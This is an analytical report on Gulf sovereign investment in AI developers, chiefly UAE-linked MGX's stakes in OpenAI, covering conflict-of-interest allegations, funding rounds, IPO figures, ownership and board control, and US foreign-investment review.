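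World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, called any link to the chip decisions "100% false" and said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part in the deal. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026), a person close to Witkoff said that officials had briefed Witkoff on the G42 negotiations but that he was not involved in them.

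The investors have said much less. G42 did not immediately respond to Weiss, and the articles by Weiss, The Philadelphia Inquirer, and Bruggeman and Brennan do not quote Sheikh Tahnoon or anyone speaking for Aryam.

Trump has denied knowing about the $500 million Abu Dhabi stake in his family's crypto company. In February he told reporters "I don't know about it" and said his family was handling the business (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake*, 2026). In November he confirmed that he co-owned the company but again said he knew nothing about its investors (IBTimes UK, *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'*, 2026). Later that month a Democratic lawmaker again questioned the timing of the deal, and the company and the White House again denied a conflict of interest (IBTimes UK, *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal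 Faces Fresh Questions*, 2026).

If Trump did not know about the 49% stake, it cannot have influenced his decisions in 2025. But World Liberty had publicly announced MGX's use of USD1 almost two weeks before the chip agreement. Reporters had also asked him about the stake five months before the Commerce Department eased controls in July 2026, so ignorance is a poor defence for that decision.

The trust is also a weak answer to concerns about a conflict of interest. Bruggeman and Brennan note that a blind trust, which keeps an official from knowing about or controlling his investments, typically has an independent trustee. Trump's children manage this one, and he still benefits when World Liberty makes money. By the ordinary definition, an official has a conflict of interest when he could gain privately from a public decision, whether or not the gain changes the decision, so Trump's conflict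 is documented.

The claim that money from Abu Dhabi bought access to the chips has not been established. The administration's stated reason for selling them was to keep the Gulf states away from Chinese technology. In November 2025 it also authorised exports to Saudi companies, according to the headline of a Reuters report that the five senators cite. A payment from Abu Dhabi is a less likely explanation for a policy that also helped Saudi Arabia.

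Some of the ten policy actions that Senate Banking Democrats list are also weak evidence of a favour to the UAE. Withdrawing the Biden-era chip rule affected many countries, and another item is G42's announcement of its own part in a State Department programme.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Bruggeman and Brennan that Trump might have made the same decision without the money, "but we've got no way to know that".

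### Influence without votes or a board seat

World Liberty's investors had 49% of the company and two associates on its board, so their purchase doesn't show that money can bring influence without votes. The Binance payment is a closer example, because MGX could benefit World Liberty just by choosing how to pay a third company. Senate Banking Democrats calculate that the transaction raised the value of USD1 in circulation from $127 million to over $2.1 billion.

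Warren and fellow senator Jeff Merkley wrote in a letter to MGX and Binance about the arrangement that the launch of a stablecoin tied to a sitting president was "an unprecedented conflict of interest". MGX may have had a commercial reason to use USD1, since Binance had written the basic code behind it and may have preferred to be paid in it. Whatever MGX's motive, the payment benefited the president's family.

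Abu Dhabi could benefit OpenAI by buying its products, offering it cheap computing capacity or promising to join the next round. It could also withhold these benefits without a shareholder vote. Other large investors that do business with OpenAI, such as Amazon and Nvidia, have the same kind of influence, but a state might use it for political ends. Nobody has shown Abu Dhabi doing so at OpenAI.

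The World Liberty affair matters to OpenAI mainly because it could weaken the company's protection from improper pressure. Corporate law limits what a small shareholder can demand, and federal agencies can review foreign investments and block chip exports. But those agencies answer to a president whose family has received money from MGX's chairman. That connection might make them less willing to confront the chairman, though this too is a prediction.

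### Surveillance and repression

The human rights objection would apply even if MGX never asked OpenAI for anything. Part of the objection is that profits from AI would enrich a repressive government. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, contrasts Anthropic's stated wish to keep AI away from repressive regimes with its part-ownership by "the repressive dictatorship of Abu Dhabi". Amodei had already admitted this problem to his staff. In his defence, he said Anthropic needed the money, which explains the choice but doesn't reduce the harm.

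The other concern is that the Emirati state might use AI against people. Senate Banking Democrats report that Peng Xiao once ran a social media app that American intelligence agencies identified as a spying tool. They quote a New York Times report that the Emirati government was using the app to track its users' movements and conversations. Peng Xiao has been on MGX's board since the company began, so the allegation concerns someone who helps oversee its investments. The public knows of the intelligence finding through a newspaper report, and no court has tested it.

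Critics also point to the war in Sudan, which has killed more than 150,000 people. Members of Congress objected to the $1.4 billion arms sale because of evidence that the UAE was supplying weapons to one side, the Rapid Support Forces. The allegation doesn't involve AI, but it is relevant to how the Emirati government might use a powerful technology.

Defenders can reply that the UAE does not need shares to get AI, since it can buy access like any other customer or download publicly released models. If OpenAI refused MGX's money, Emirati security agencies would lose little or nothing. This is a good answer to the claim that the investment itself enables surveillance, so the objection applies more directly to OpenAI's contracts with the UAE than to its shareholders.

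The investment could still matter if OpenAI found an Emirati agency misusing its models. OpenAI would have to decide whether to cut off a government whose funds were among its largest backers, perhaps shortly before it needed to raise money again. A company with other sources of capital could make that decision more freely.

Some of that capital might come from a coalition of democracies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that no democracy, not even the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and recommends that democracies pool their capital markets, power generation and supply chains. Governments would need years to build such a coalition, and OpenAI wanted its money within weeks.

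## How far OpenAI and its rivals depend on Gulf money

The UAE can use its investment as leverage only if OpenAI would struggle to replace the money. Gulf investors have probably supplied a small part of what the leading AI developers have raised, and technology companies, SoftBank and the stock market have supplied far more. OpenAI's autumn round looks different, because no report names an investor from outside the Gulf that has promised it billions of dollars.

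### Gulf investments in four AI developers

Gulf investors have bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their documented link with Mistral, a French developer, is a plan to build data centres. The table leaves out MGX's purchase of shares from OpenAI employees, because that money did not go to the company.

| Developer | Date | Gulf investors | Size of round | Gulf share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
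| OpenAI | October 2024 | MGX | $6.6 billion | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | 2025 | MGX | Up to $40 billion | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | MGX | $122 billion | Not disclosed, at most about 7% |
| OpenAI | Autumn 2026 | MGX and other UAE investors | Up to $20 billion, with $11 billion received | Not disclosed, reportedly several billion dollars |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | Qatar Investment Authority | $13 billion | Not disclosed |
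| Anthropic | February 2026 | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | $30 billion | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | $65 billion | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | MGX | $93.5 billion IPO | Not disclosed |
| xAI | December 2024 | Kingdom Holding, Oman Investment Authority, Qatar Investment Authority | – | Not disclosed |
| xAI | January to February 2026 | Humain, MGX | $20 billion | Humain 15%, MGX not disclosed |
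| Mistral | By November 2026 | MGX | Data centre venture, no share purchase | – |

MGX has backed OpenAI since at least October 2024, when it joined a round that valued the company at $157 billion, according to *中东财团，巨资布局AI赛道！* in the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times. OpenAI's valuation has since risen about eightfold.

Qatar's sovereign fund has repeatedly bought Anthropic shares. Anthropic (2025) named it among the significant investors in its September 2025 round. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists it in the February 2026 round, and Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that it bought more in May. At least two Gulf governments have therefore invested in Anthropic, while MGX and its unnamed UAE partners are the only Gulf investors that reporters have linked to OpenAI's autumn round.

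Varghese reported that MGX, Mistral and the French state investment bank Bpifrance had announced plans for up to three gigawatts of computing capacity, with priority access for Mistral. Mistral could come to rely on that capacity without selling MGX any shares.

### Why the Gulf share is usually unknown

Only one contribution in the table has a public amount. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain, a Saudi AI company backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund (PIF), put $3 billion into xAI's $20 billion round. MGX also invested in the round, so Gulf investors supplied more than 15% of it.

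Developers normally announce a round's total and name the investors, but not how much each one invested. Anthropic's announcement of its May round, posted on the website of Singapore's sovereign fund GIC, names six co-leads and includes MGX in a longer list of significant investors. MGX had co-led the February round, so it may have contributed a smaller share of the May round. It could still have invested more money in May, since that round was more than twice as large.

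Knowing what MGX paid would not show exactly how much came from the Gulf, because some of the money in its $49 billion fund came from North America, Asia and Europe. Gulf money can also reach a startup through another investor's fund. PIF and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala made large investments in SoftBank's first Vision Fund, launched in 2017, but a startup's list of shareholders would have shown only SoftBank's fund.

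Stock market filings may not reveal Gulf funds' stakes, because American companies generally have to name only outside shareholders who own more than 5% of a class of voting shares. MGX's stake in Anthropic was worth at least as much as its paper gain of about $20 billion. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) put Anthropic's value at just under $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading, so MGX owned at least about 1.1% of the company.

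MGX supplied at most about 7% of the money in OpenAI's March round, or about 10% if Amazon never pays its conditional $35 billion. These maximums assume that MGX supplied everything that came from funds other than SoftBank, which together put in less than $9 billion. Its true share was much lower, because more than 20 other institutions also took part.

Gulf investors' share of OpenAI's fundraising across 2026 would also be limited, at about 13%, even if MGX had supplied the full $9 billion in March and the UAE group then committed another $9 billion in the autumn. That share assumes the autumn round reaches its target, which would bring the year's total to $142 billion.

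### Compared with technology companies, SoftBank, lenders and the stock market

Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion in March, five times the maximum the UAE funds discussed investing in the autumn. Technology companies have also been large backers of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had invested around $8 billion in the company since 2023. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares alongside the November IPO.

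SoftBank paid OpenAI $30 billion in 2025 and promised another $30 billion in March 2026. No Gulf fund is known to have invested nearly as much. SoftBank reportedly plans to invest several hundred million dollars in the autumn, a tiny fraction of its earlier investments.

Developers can also use debt to get equipment. Securities Times reported in October that banks were finding lenders for a $60 billion financing of AI chips, the largest of its kind. The money would buy Google chips for Anthropic to lease, with payments starting only after delivery. Lenders can accept this because they have a claim on the chips or the lease payments. OpenAI's shareholders have no such protection, which is one reason debt cannot fully replace share sales for a company making large losses.

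The stock market has recently supplied more than any Gulf fund could. News reports put the size of Anthropic's IPO at anything from $79 billion to more than $100 billion, depending on what they count. The company's two announcements explain most of the differences. It set the price at $83 a share on 18 November and gave the number of shares on sale (Anthropic, 2026), then reported the final totals two days later (Anthropic, 2026). All the figures are before fees.

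| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $79.4 billion | New shares that Anthropic planned to sell when it set the price |
| $81.3 billion | Those shares plus the ones existing shareholders were selling |
| $91.6 billion | Anthropic's own proceeds, including extra shares that the banks had an option to buy |
| $93.5 billion | The complete IPO, including the extra shares and existing shareholders' sales |
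| $119.5 billion | The complete IPO plus the $26.0 billion sale to technology companies |

The best figure for the IPO alone is $93.5 billion. Landymore's $81 billion omits the extra shares, and Faisal's "more than $100 billion" is correct only if it includes the private sale.

After raising that much, Anthropic needs Gulf investors far less than it did when Amodei wrote his July 2025 memo. Even before the IPO it had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future lease obligations for compute and infrastructure in the filing, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic will probably need more capital, but it can now seek it on the stock market.

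xAI has the same option through SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in its own IPO in June. OpenAI does not have it yet, so of the three American developers it is the most exposed to the wishes of a few large private investors.

OpenAI's exposure depends on how soon it needs the money. Faisal's outlet, Paktechstan, relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026. At that rate, the $11 billion from the first close would last about three months, and the full $20 billion a little over five. In the much larger March round, investors promised $87 billion, excluding Amazon's conditional money. If all of it arrived, that would last almost two years at the 2026 rate. OpenAI probably would not have run out of cash in December without the UAE. But it plans to spend much more in later years, and failing to complete one round would make the next harder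 to raise.

### Whether Gulf investment in AI is growing

Gulf investment in AI has very likely grown in dollar terms since 2024. MGX joined a $6.6 billion OpenAI round in October 2024, and Gulf funds joined rounds of $20 billion to $122 billion in 2026. Their spending would have stayed flat only if they had taken much smaller shares of the later rounds.

Wider surveys of sovereign investors support this. The data firm Global SWF counted $66 billion of sovereign investment in AI and digitalisation worldwide in 2025, according to Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*. Mubadala accounted for $12.9 billion, Kuwait's fund for $6 billion and Qatar's for $4 billion, together more than a third of the total. Most of that money may not have gone to developers of frontier AI, since digitalisation includes much else.

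Other statistics exaggerate the growth. According to S&P Global's *Sovereign wealth fund private market deals soar, pension fund activity slows* (2026), the value of deals backed by sovereign funds almost tripled, from $67 billion in 2024 to $199.9 billion in 2025, while the number of deals rose by only 13%. But S&P Global counts the whole value of each deal, so a fund that pays $1 billion towards a $40 billion purchase adds $40 billion to the total.

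The overall pace of Gulf funds' investment may have slowed in 2026. Doubling Belbagi's record figure for the first half gives about $108 billion for the year, less than the $126 billion that Global SWF counted from the seven main Gulf funds in 2025. However, the two counts may not cover exactly the same funds.

Gulf sovereign funds put about $29.3 billion into technology and digital infrastructure worldwide in the first ten months of 2026, according to *29 26 مليار دولار استثمارات الخليج بالتكنولوجيا* (2026) in the Kuwaiti newspaper Al-Anba. The newspaper describes this as an increase.

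It is much less certain that the Gulf's share of AI funding has grown, because other investors have also been putting in more. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the data firm Dealroom cited by Ya Libnan. That was nearly double the total for all of 2025. Even if all of the $29.3 billion had gone to AI companies, it would equal only 7% of the $416.6 billion, despite covering four more months. The percentage could be too low if Al-Anba's figure leaves out MGX or companies such as Humain, but it doesn't support the idea that Gulf funds are taking over AI finance.

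OpenAI is the one developer where the Gulf share of funding probably rose. MGX supplied at most 7% of the March round. If "several billion dollars" means at least $2 billion, the UAE group's commitment would be 10% or more of the autumn round. This comparison relies on the untraced November report of the commitment. Much of the rise also comes from the autumn round being much smaller, so UAE investors could have put in the same amount both times.

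### The view that Gulf funds are filling a gap

The UAE funds may have become OpenAI's largest backers mainly because other investors declined, rather than through the deliberate strategy that both supporters and critics of Gulf investment tend to describe. A November commentary in 金融界 made a version of this argument, saying that sovereign funds had taken the leading role and established technology investors a secondary one. It relied on the November report of what the UAE group and SoftBank were expected to invest.

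OpenAI gave investors several reasons to hesitate. In September it told them that its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had said a month before, according to Landymore. The figure fell because revenue was counted differently. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) cites sources who said that the $70 billion figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic's does.

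Suppose a cloud company sells $100 of access to OpenAI's models and passes $20 on to OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue from that sale is $100 under one accounting method and $20 under the other. OpenAI therefore did not lose $20 billion of sales between the two announcements. But an investor who had relied on the higher figure of $70 billion would have thought that $1.4 trillion was 20 times revenue. With revenue at $50 billion, even the reduced price of $1.25 trillion is 25 times revenue.

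The change also makes OpenAI look worse beside Anthropic than it should. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). Its IPO valued it at $1.5 trillion, about 19 times that revenue. OpenAI's valuation was about 18 times its revenue under the method that gives $70 billion, so the two multiples were much closer than the $50 billion figure suggests.

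The companies differ more in their losses. OpenAI's operating loss was about $13.5 billion in the third quarter and Anthropic's was $567 million, according to Financial Times reporting quoted in The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). OpenAI lost more from operations in those three months than Anthropic had in its whole history.

OpenAI's filing is still confidential, so there are no public accounts to confirm the exact size of its loss. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter. Adjusted figures usually leave out share-based pay, which the $13.5 billion includes, and this would account for most or all of the difference. The lower figure is closer to the cash OpenAI spent on operations, while the higher one also reflects the cost to shareholders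 of issuing new shares to staff.

Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion over nine months is a third figure that could mislead, because it makes Anthropic look like the company in trouble. Most of the loss came from the accounting for convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it would owe to the noteholders. Anthropic had to record that increase as a loss, although it paid out no cash. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's cash flow was positive in the first half of the year.

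### What Anthropic's IPO price did to OpenAI's

Anthropic's listing gave OpenAI's investors their first public price for a company that mainly builds frontier AI, and the Financial Times reported that the price hurt OpenAI. Investors had expected Anthropic to list at about $2 trillion, but it set its price at $1.5 trillion. According to Faisal, the newspaper said this made OpenAI's own valuation harder to defend. An investor in both companies told the newspaper that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI", and two investors said OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved.

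Anyone who bought OpenAI shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation would then start with a loss. Although the IPO planned for early 2027 was a reason to buy, investors who waited for it could perhaps pay less and read audited accounts first. Landymore reported that investors had complained to the newspaper about how little they could see of OpenAI's finances.

However, Anthropic's IPO was disappointing only in comparison with the hoped-for $2 trillion valuation. The $83 price was above the initial range of $70 to $78, and Anthropic increased the number of shares on sale from 825 million to 980 million. The shares rose 17% on their first day, which brought Anthropic most of the way back to $2 trillion and gave people who bought at the IPO price an immediate profit.

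Shares in AI companies were falling generally, which is OpenAI's best defence. *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) described heavy selling of Google, Amazon and Intel, and one investor told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble". Landymore adds that the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections raised fears of tighter regulation. The fall explains why both OpenAI and Anthropic had to accept less than they had hoped for, but not why OpenAI was short of buyers while investors ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic had on offer.

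The number of orders overstates demand, because investors in a popular IPO often ask for more shares than they want, expecting to get only some of them. Some investors may also have preferred Anthropic's shares to OpenAI's, whatever they thought of the two businesses, because listed shares are easier to sell and the prospectus gave buyers far more information. Still, the largest IPO in history could hardly have happened if investors had generally disliked AI in November.

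Nvidia's choices suggest the same thing. It was due to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the IPO, as much as the UAE funds had discussed putting into OpenAI. Nvidia had promised OpenAI $30 billion in March, but it does not appear on any list of investors in the autumn round. It may have thought it already owned enough of OpenAI, or OpenAI may not have asked it to invest.

### Whether the UAE funds filled the gap

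Other investors held back, but the timing suggests that the UAE funds did not step in to replace them. The funds were already discussing taking up to a third of the round in early October, before OpenAI reduced either its price or its target. MGX had also bought OpenAI shares repeatedly since 2024, when OpenAI had no trouble finding investors, so a shortage of other investors is not needed to explain its interest in buying more.

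The amounts are even stronger evidence against the view that Gulf investors filled the gap, because most of it stayed open. OpenAI cut its $30 billion target and was still short of the lower one in early December. There is also no sign that the UAE group went beyond the $10 billion it had first discussed.

Large investors such as Coatue, T. Rowe Price and SoftBank also joined the round or planned to, so Gulf funds were not alone in being willing to pay OpenAI's price. This is weaker evidence that independent investors were willing to pay it, because all of these firms, like MGX, already owned OpenAI shares and would benefit from keeping the valuation high. No report has named a new investor making a large commitment.

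The gap-filling view is therefore right about OpenAI's weaker bargaining position but probably wrong about the UAE's role. When Amazon and Nvidia were promising tens of billions of dollars, MGX was one investor among many and OpenAI could have managed without it. In the autumn, other investors offered less, and OpenAI would have struggled to replace a commitment of several billion dollars. This made the UAE's money matter more, even if the UAE did not increase its offer.

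### How long Gulf funds can keep paying

Funds from the six Arab states of the Gulf Cooperation Council manage about $5.7 trillion, according to *The U.S. and Europe feared the Iran conflict* (Hancock, 2026). Most of that is already in property, companies and other assets, some of which would take years to sell, so the funds' recent spending is a better guide to how much they could invest next year. The five biggest spenders, from Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar, invested almost $26 billion between March and May 2026, during the war with Iran. Global SWF judged this faster than their average pace in the five years before the war.

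A $10 billion investment in OpenAI would equal almost two-fifths of what those five funds spent in three months. The UAE could afford that occasionally, but even all five funds together could not pay for OpenAI's plans. At their spring pace, they would invest about $104 billion a year in total, while OpenAI plans to spend an average of $120 billion a year on compute alone.

The war both helps and hurts this capacity. In October, Njiraini's *Gulf States Prove Resilient in the Face of US-Iran Conflict* (2026) argued that foreign reserves and rising oil prices were sustaining the Gulf economies. In December, Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf's plans for life after oil* (2026) was gloomier, arguing that the war was speeding up the world's switch to electricity and a fall in oil revenue, while straining the reserves that Gulf states had set aside to adapt. They could both be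 right, because high prices bring in cash now, provided exporters can ship their oil, but also give customers a reason to stop using it. OpenAI needs its investors mostly over the next few years, so the long-term decline in oil revenue matters less to it than the war's damage and disruption.

That damage worsened late in the year. In November an attack struck the Riyadh skyscraper named after PIF, according to *Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 faces a costly war test* (Hancock, 2026), and Kuwait condemned Iranian attacks as a dangerous escalation. Most of the reassuring evidence about sovereign funds is older. The record investment figures cover the first half of the year, and Martin's forecast that the year would be one of the funds' busiest dates from early October. A government that has to repair infrastructure or buy more air defences might call on its sovereign fund for cash, leaving fund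 managers less to invest abroad.

Saudi Arabia is the most likely to cut back. About 80% of PIF's portfolio is now at home, and the five-year strategy it launched in April concentrates on six areas, which include tourism, manufacturing and the new city of Neom but not AI. *Saudi’s economic transformation collides with war and falling FDI* (Hancock, 2026) reported in October that foreign investment in the kingdom was also falling, which leaves PIF with more of its domestic plans to pay for. Humain, a company PIF backs, put $3 billion into xAI, the only Gulf contribution whose size is known. Qatar's fund had slowed too, investing about $2 billion less per quarter after the war began.

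Abu Dhabi, which matters most to OpenAI, shows fewer signs of strain. Investors have already committed $49 billion to MGX's main fund, so MGX doesn't have to ask the government for money for each purchase. MGX aims to invest roughly $10 billion a year. At that rate, $49 billion would last about five years, but MGX has already spent part of it.

But OpenAI has to compete for Abu Dhabi's money. MGX and its partners have completed their purchase of Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it, Varghese reported. The AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi will cost around $30 billion. L'imad, a $300 billion fund that the emirate enlarged in January, was looking to join the Saudi and Qatari funds in putting about $24 billion into Paramount Skydance's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. That media deal would take more Gulf money than OpenAI's entire autumn round. The region's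 funds are also taking on a growing role at home, according to *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2026), a paper from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf.

Abu Dhabi can probably afford further investments of a few billion dollars in OpenAI for several years, unless the war does much more damage to the UAE. OpenAI's need for them depends more on its own sales than on oil. It has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026. That $70 billion increase would be seven times the largest sum the UAE funds ever discussed. If revenue falls well short of the forecast, a few billion dollars from Abu Dhabi would not cover the difference, and OpenAI would have to raise far more elsewhere or build less.

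## How much say a stake of about one percent gives

Even the largest investment the UAE funds discussed in the autumn would have bought less than 1% of OpenAI. Shares alone would give them very little power, because a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and several other shareholders own far more. Investors can sometimes negotiate extra rights, but no outlet has reported that anyone did so in this round.

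### What the money would buy

OpenAI has not disclosed any investor's stake in the round, so the percentages here are calculations. Each is the amount invested divided by the post-money valuation. *OpenAI cuts its valuation target to $1.25tn* (Dina, 2026) reported a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion. Adding $20 billion in new money gives a post-money valuation of $1.27 trillion, so $10 billion would buy 10/1,270 of the company, or about 0.79%.

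| New investment | Stake | What the amount represents |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.04% | An illustration of "several hundred million", the range reported for Coatue and SoftBank |
| $3 billion | 0.24% | A low reading of the UAE group's "several billion" |
| $8 billion | 0.63% | A high reading of the same phrase |
| $10 billion | 0.79% | The most the UAE funds discussed |
| $20 billion | 1.6% | The whole round |

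OpenAI first proposed raising $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.4 trillion. On those terms, $10 billion would have bought 0.70% of the company. The price cut gave every investor a stake about an eighth larger for the same money.

Earlier holdings would add to these figures. In March 2026, MGX spent less than $9 billion on shares, which bought at most about 1.1% of the company and probably much less.

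MGX could own more of OpenAI through its early purchases than through its latest one. In October 2024, when investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, $1 billion bought about 0.64% of the company, roughly what $8 billion would buy now, though later share sales have reduced that percentage. A total stake above 2% is possible, but nothing public confirms it.

### Who owns the rest

OpenAI is a nonprofit that controls a company. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that since October 2025 the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company that sells shares is OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity.

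When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. SoftBank had roughly 11% after completing its 2025 investment, according to Outlook Business' *SoftBank Completes $41 Bn OpenAI Investment, Takes Roughly 11% Stake*.

OpenAI has since sold many new shares, so each existing share represents a smaller percentage of the company. The estimates below assume that investors pay everything they promised in March, that the autumn round reaches $20 billion, and that OpenAI issues no other shares.

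| Holder | Last reported stake before March 2026 | Estimate after the autumn round |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% | 23% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22% |
| SoftBank | About 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | None reported | 6% |
| Nvidia | None reported | 3.5% |
| UAE funds, new shares only | – | At most 0.8% |

An ownership table that circulated online in April 2026 gives higher figures for the two largest holders. Particle News reports that it lists Microsoft at 26.79% and the Foundation at 25.8%. According to Parameter, the table appears to draw on public filings and sales between investors.

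It probably overstates both stakes. The table includes a 3.47% stake for Nvidia, which matches the $30 billion Nvidia promised in March. But OpenAI sold about a seventh of the company in that round, so the older stakes should have shrunk by about a seventh, but they barely change in the table. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of the restructuring that includes a former OpenAI employee, valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September. At the March valuation, that would be about 23%, much closer to the estimate above.

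All these holders have far larger stakes than the UAE funds. A new investor would have to put in more than $370 billion at the autumn price to match Microsoft's estimated 23%, and even that stake does not give Microsoft control. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, suspects that technology companies stop short of controlling stakes in AI developers only because larger stakes would "raise red flags".

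### Who appoints and removes the directors

In most companies, shareholders elect the board, and a large enough group of them can replace it. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints every director of the company through Class N shares, which only it holds. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records this among the commitments OpenAI made in return for the state not opposing its restructuring. Delaware News (2025) lists the same power among the commitments Delaware's attorney general secured.

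Under the memorandum, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval, with narrow exceptions, before it creates or issues shares that can vote in the election of directors. OpenAI's management therefore could not, on its own, promise Abu Dhabi a vote on the board's membership in exchange for a larger investment. The Foundation would also have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to the loss of its sole right to appoint directors.

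Other shareholders have some power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a provision in the company's certificate of incorporation allowing removal by a two-thirds vote of shareholders. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

A small investor would rarely change the result of such a vote. On the estimates above, the Foundation and Microsoft hold about 45% between them. If both opposed a removal, the other 55% would fall well short of two-thirds. If only the Foundation opposed it, about 85% of the remaining shares would have to support it. An extra 0.8% could decide a very close vote, but the Foundation would then appoint the replacement.

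Investors have even less formal power over safety. The memorandum requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance.

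These protections depend on the people who apply them. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are largely supervising themselves. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the safety committee had its own staff. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, to its board and that committee. Like Kolter, Christiano can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

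Directors can also have ties to investors that don't involve shares. Adebayo Ogunlesi, who was on both boards when the restructuring closed, co-founded Global Infrastructure Partners, the BlackRock business that bought Aligned Data Centers with MGX. Dina (2026) wrote in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that the two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, brought "Wall Street pedigree". Not For Private Gain notes that both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

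The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the board decides who qualifies. Nothing public suggests that Ogunlesi has favoured MGX or BlackRock, but his position shows that a business relationship can put someone closer to OpenAI's decisions than a 1% stake would.

The planned IPO adds some uncertainty, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the safety committee's contractual powers would survive it. Under the memorandum, only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares, so investors could ask for that but not force it.

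### Rights an investor could negotiate

Private investors often ask for more than shares. A large investor may want a board seat, or an observer who attends board meetings and reads the papers but doesn't vote. It may also want regular financial accounts, a veto over certain decisions, or the right to buy enough shares in later rounds to maintain its percentage stake.

OpenAI's legal structure allows for special terms. *Our structure* describes all shareholders as owning "the same type of traditional stock". But the company's certificate authorises about 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Preferred shares can carry rights that common shares lack, such as being paid first if someone buys the company. Reports on the autumn round do not specify whether investors are buying common or preferred shares.

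Protection against a low IPO price would be especially valuable, since OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion. If the UAE funds invested $10 billion for 0.79%, and OpenAI's shares were worth $1 trillion in total just before it listed, the funds' stake would be worth about $7.9 billion. A clause that fully protected them would give them enough extra shares to raise their stake to 1%, worth $10 billion.

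If every investor in a $20 billion round had that protection, OpenAI's other shareholders would lose about $4.3 billion of value to them. The clause would still give the UAE funds hardly any more votes. It would affect OpenAI's decisions mainly by making a low-priced IPO more expensive for existing shareholders, who might then prefer to wait.

None of these rights appears in the published accounts of the round, which cover its price, size, deadline and likely investors, and a separate negotiation over computing capacity. Their absence is only mild evidence that no special rights exist, because investment contracts are private. But reporters sometimes learn of unusual terms, as Bloomberg Law did with the conditions on Amazon's money in the March round.

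The fixed price that Stanciuc described in early October left investors little room for special requests. By December, OpenAI was short of buyers, so an investor ready to commit several billion dollars could have asked for more, unless it had already signed.

Delaware law also lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue if they believe the directors have failed to balance profit against the public purpose. Before the company is listed, those suing must together own at least 2% of its shares. All the shares sold in the autumn round would fall short of that. After an IPO, shares worth $2 million would be enough, so listing would give this right to MGX and thousands of other investors.

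### How the United States reviews foreign investments

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury secretary, examines foreign investments for risks to national security. It can attach conditions to a deal, and the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell.

Its oldest power covers deals that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. Control means the ability to decide important matters, and no fixed percentage defines it. An investor with 10% or less of the votes falls outside this power if its investment is purely passive, meaning it has no role in running the business and doesn't plan to seek one. A 1% stake would normally pass that test easily.

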